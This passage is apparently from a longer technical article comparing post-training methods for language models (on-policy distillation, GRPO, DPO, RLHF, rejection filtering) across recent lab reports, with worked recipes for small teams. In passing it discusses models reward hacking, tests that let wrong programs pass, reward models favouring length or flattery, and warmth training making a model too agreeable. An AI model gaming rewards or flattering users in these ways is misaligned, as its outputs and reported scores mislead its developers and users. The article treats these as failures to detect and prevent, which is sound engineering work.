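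If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and −1.10 when the teacher gives it 0.1. Averaged over the student's own samples, these updates reduce the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. The student learns from fresh samples, as in GRPO, but gets a score for each token instead of one for the whole answer. Xiaomi also adds an advantage based on the final outcome, so the student can outperform its teachers.

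According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), this design is meant to avoid both the "see-saw" effect, where gains in one skill cause losses in another, and the mismatch that arises when a student learns from a fixed set of its teachers' answers. The finished student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the specialist.

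The report's claim that distillation preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain is too strong, though. The student's creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the student scored 45.4 and the best teacher scored 51.7.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, in which DeepSeek trains each specialist model with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then distils the specialists into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek uses more than ten teachers and compares their probabilities with the student's across the whole vocabulary, not just for the sampled token.

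NVIDIA changed its approach within six months. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps this joint stage but adds more than ten specialist models, because as the number of tasks grew, each batch contained too few examples from any one area. NVIDIA then distilled in two rounds, and some second-round teachers started from the improved student.

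Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a simpler way to merge specialist models. Microsoft AI trained three specialists with a variant of GRPO: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their filtered answers and finished with a light stage of reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI also used this kind of fine-tuning during the specialists' training, to recover from failed runs and to transfer progress to a new base model. About a million reasoning traces were enough to match the model that wrote them, and much larger datasets risked leaving too little variety for further reinforcement learning. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone. Filtering out traces with wrong answers made little difference. The model that wrote the traces was already strong,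 and imitating its reasoning seems to have mattered more than removing its mistakes.

Some developers don't merge specialist models. According to Lambert and Timbers, Kimi K2.5 was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then joint reinforcement learning on text and images, while GLM-5 went through reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning in turn.

### Where DPO and filtering remain

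DPO is not a main training stage for MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra or MAI-Thinking-1. Lambert still finds it in smaller or more open projects, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which uses partly refreshed data. He also lists Nemotron 3, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) outlines post-training as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many environments and RLHF, without DPO.

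Lambert thinks DPO works well when a model has learned from many different teachers, as Olmo has, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He suggests that most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods with a higher peak performance than DPO. He offers these explanations as hypotheses, and the reports from the four larger projects don't test them.

Filtering remains common, often before reinforcement learning begins. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA applied rejection sampling to another model's solutions to competitive programming problems. It discarded programs for its graphics chips that failed to compile or gave wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest. It used a reward model to select the best of several chat answers. NVIDIA also removed some coding sessions that showed bad habits, such as editing code without running any tests, even if they completed the task.

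Developers also filter the problems they use for reinforcement learning. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes selecting agent tasks of intermediate difficulty in advance. Microsoft AI samples 16 answers to each problem and continues only if between 5% and 80% pass. It then generates 128 more and trains on the problem if between 10% and 80% of those pass.

Developers now use RLHF as one part of a larger training process. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a specialist model for chat that NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. Its reward model compares each new answer with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B. Microsoft AI also trained its helpfulness specialist partly with a reward model based on human preferences.

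Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough detail to show how they divide training between these methods, so the open reports may not reflect how the strongest models are trained.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends most on the kind of feedback available. If a program can check the answers, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning can use the results directly, without preference labels. Microsoft AI found checkable rewards less prone to reward hacking than other rewards and less sensitive to repeated passes over the same data. For qualities that people have to judge, such as tone, DPO is the starting point that requires the fewest resources. A separate reward model becomes more attractive if the team also has many unlabelled prompts and the compute to sample answers to them. KTO suits products that collect only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

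With a verifier, the next thing to measure is how often the current model passes on each problem. GRPO needs groups with both passes and failures, and filtering needs at least one pass. For a single problem, the numbers are:

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with both passes and failures | Samples needed for a 90% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2,302 |
| 2% | 15% | 114 |
| 10% | 57% | 22 |
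| 50% | 99% | 4 |

If only 0.1% of a model's sampled answers are correct, a team should usually look for easier problems, human solutions or a stronger teacher model before sampling more. At a few per cent, a large round of filtering can collect enough correct answers to start training. From about 10%, small GRPO groups contain both correct and incorrect answers more than half the time, and reinforcement learning becomes much more efficient.

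Fresh samples usually help, but generating them can take most of the compute. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement-learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated answers and 768 updated the model. A team without the compute or infrastructure for continuous sampling can still get some of the benefit by sampling once every few hundred updates, then running DPO on the new pairs or fine-tuning on the new correct answers.

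Teams with existing comparisons should check where the answers came from. If they came from the current model or a close relative, the team can start DPO immediately. Otherwise, it should first fine-tune on the preferred answers, provided they are good enough to imitate. If they aren't, the team should spend part of its labelling budget on labelling answers from its own model. A very large gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers, as in Olmo 3's pairs, may partly make up for a poor match between the answers and the team's model, but the team should test this on a small sample.

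If weaker safety behaviour would have serious consequences, the team needs to protect it explicitly, whichever method it uses. Microsoft AI found that its reward model gave a quality score of at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of responses that violated its safety policy. Averaging quality and safety scores can hide such failures. Suppose both are scored out of 5, with a weight of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for safety. A well-written but unsafe answer that scores 5 for quality and 1 for safety gets 4.2 overall, while a curt but safe refusal that scores 2 for quality and 5 for safety gets 2.6.

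Microsoft AI gives any unsafe response the minimum reward, however well written it is. The other methods can apply the same rule. A filter can discard unsafe answers before ranking the rest, and a DPO dataset can mark the unsafe answer as rejected whenever it is paired with a safe one. When a model must keep its old behaviour on many other tasks, the evidence on forgetting favours training on fresh samples over repeated passes through a fixed dataset. Including old examples also helps preserve earlier skills. Microsoft AI kept some science and coding problems in its final training stage, which focused on safety and style, because reasoning otherwise slowly got worse.

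### A small team with 10,000 comparisons on tone

Suppose a small company wants its support assistant to sound warmer, and its staff have compared 10,000 pairs of answers from the current model. DPO is the natural first choice because nobody can write a reliable test for warmth and the answers already come from the model the company will train. The team could instead train a reward model and run PPO, but it would have to build and tune a much more complicated system before it knew whether the labels were any good.

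It should hold back about 1,000 comparisons, keeping all pairs for the same prompt on the same side of the split. It can use the remaining 9,000 to try three values of β with each of two learning rates, in six short runs. If most pairs have only one label, IPO is worth including, because DPO treats a single vote as unanimous.

The held-out comparisons can reveal a broken run, but they aren't a reliable way to choose the best checkpoint. For that, staff should compare new answers from several checkpoints with the original model's, without knowing which is which. With 400 prompts and one judgement for each, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 52% could easily be chance, while 58% would be good evidence of an improvement. They should also check whether the answers have only become longer.

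Warmth could make the assistant too agreeable, so the team needs a separate test with requests it should refuse and false claims it should correct. If the assistant refuses fewer of those requests, the team can remove pairs that rank one refusal above another and add pairs in which a polite refusal is preferred to an unsafe answer. The team should then retrain from the original model, because further training of the damaged one may not fully repair it.

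If the first version works but the improvement is too small, the team can train a reward model on the same 9,000 comparisons and use it for a round of online DPO. The reward model would score 40,000 answers, eight for each of 5,000 new prompts. The staff should judge the result themselves, because the reward model may have given high scores for length or flattery rather than warmth.

### A team with a code verifier and a 2% pass rate

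Suppose a team has 2,000 programming problems with unit tests, and 2% of its model's programs pass. If every problem has a 2% pass rate, 128 samples per problem should produce about 5,120 passing programs and at least one pass on roughly 1,850 problems. If the model always solves 40 problems and never solves the others, the same 256,000 samples also produce 5,120 passes, but the model has nothing to learn from on the other 1,960 problems. The team should therefore measure the pass rate on each of a few hundred problems before choosing a method.

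Developers should also check the tests. If about 2% of all programs pass, and 1% of wrong programs pass, then about half of the passing programs are wrong. Running the passing programs on a second, hidden set of tests will remove many of the wrong ones, and reading a sample of the rest may reveal tricks that both sets miss.

If the model has some chance of solving most of the problems, a round of filtered fine-tuning is a sensible start. The team can draw 128 programs per problem, keep up to four different correct ones and fine-tune on them. Correct solutions from a stronger model would help even more, especially on problems the current model never solves. DPO could train on pairs of passing and failing programs, but earlier results with iterative DPO on code were poor, so it isn't the best method to try first.

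If the team copied a large laboratory's reinforcement-learning settings at this stage, it would waste most of its samples. At a 2% pass rate, only 28% of problems would get through Microsoft AI's first filter, which requires at least one pass in 16. Almost none would get through the second, which requires 13 passes in 128. Those filters suit a developer with many problems of intermediate difficulty, which this team doesn't yet have.

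After the first round, the team should measure the model's pass rate on every problem again. It can then use GRPO on problems with pass rates between about 10% and 80%, set aside the easier ones for occasional checks, and return to the harder ones as the model improves. If fine-tuning doesn't raise the pass rate on new problems, the team should get easier problems or better solutions before trying reinforcement learning, because more training on the same few programs will probably just make the model memorise them.
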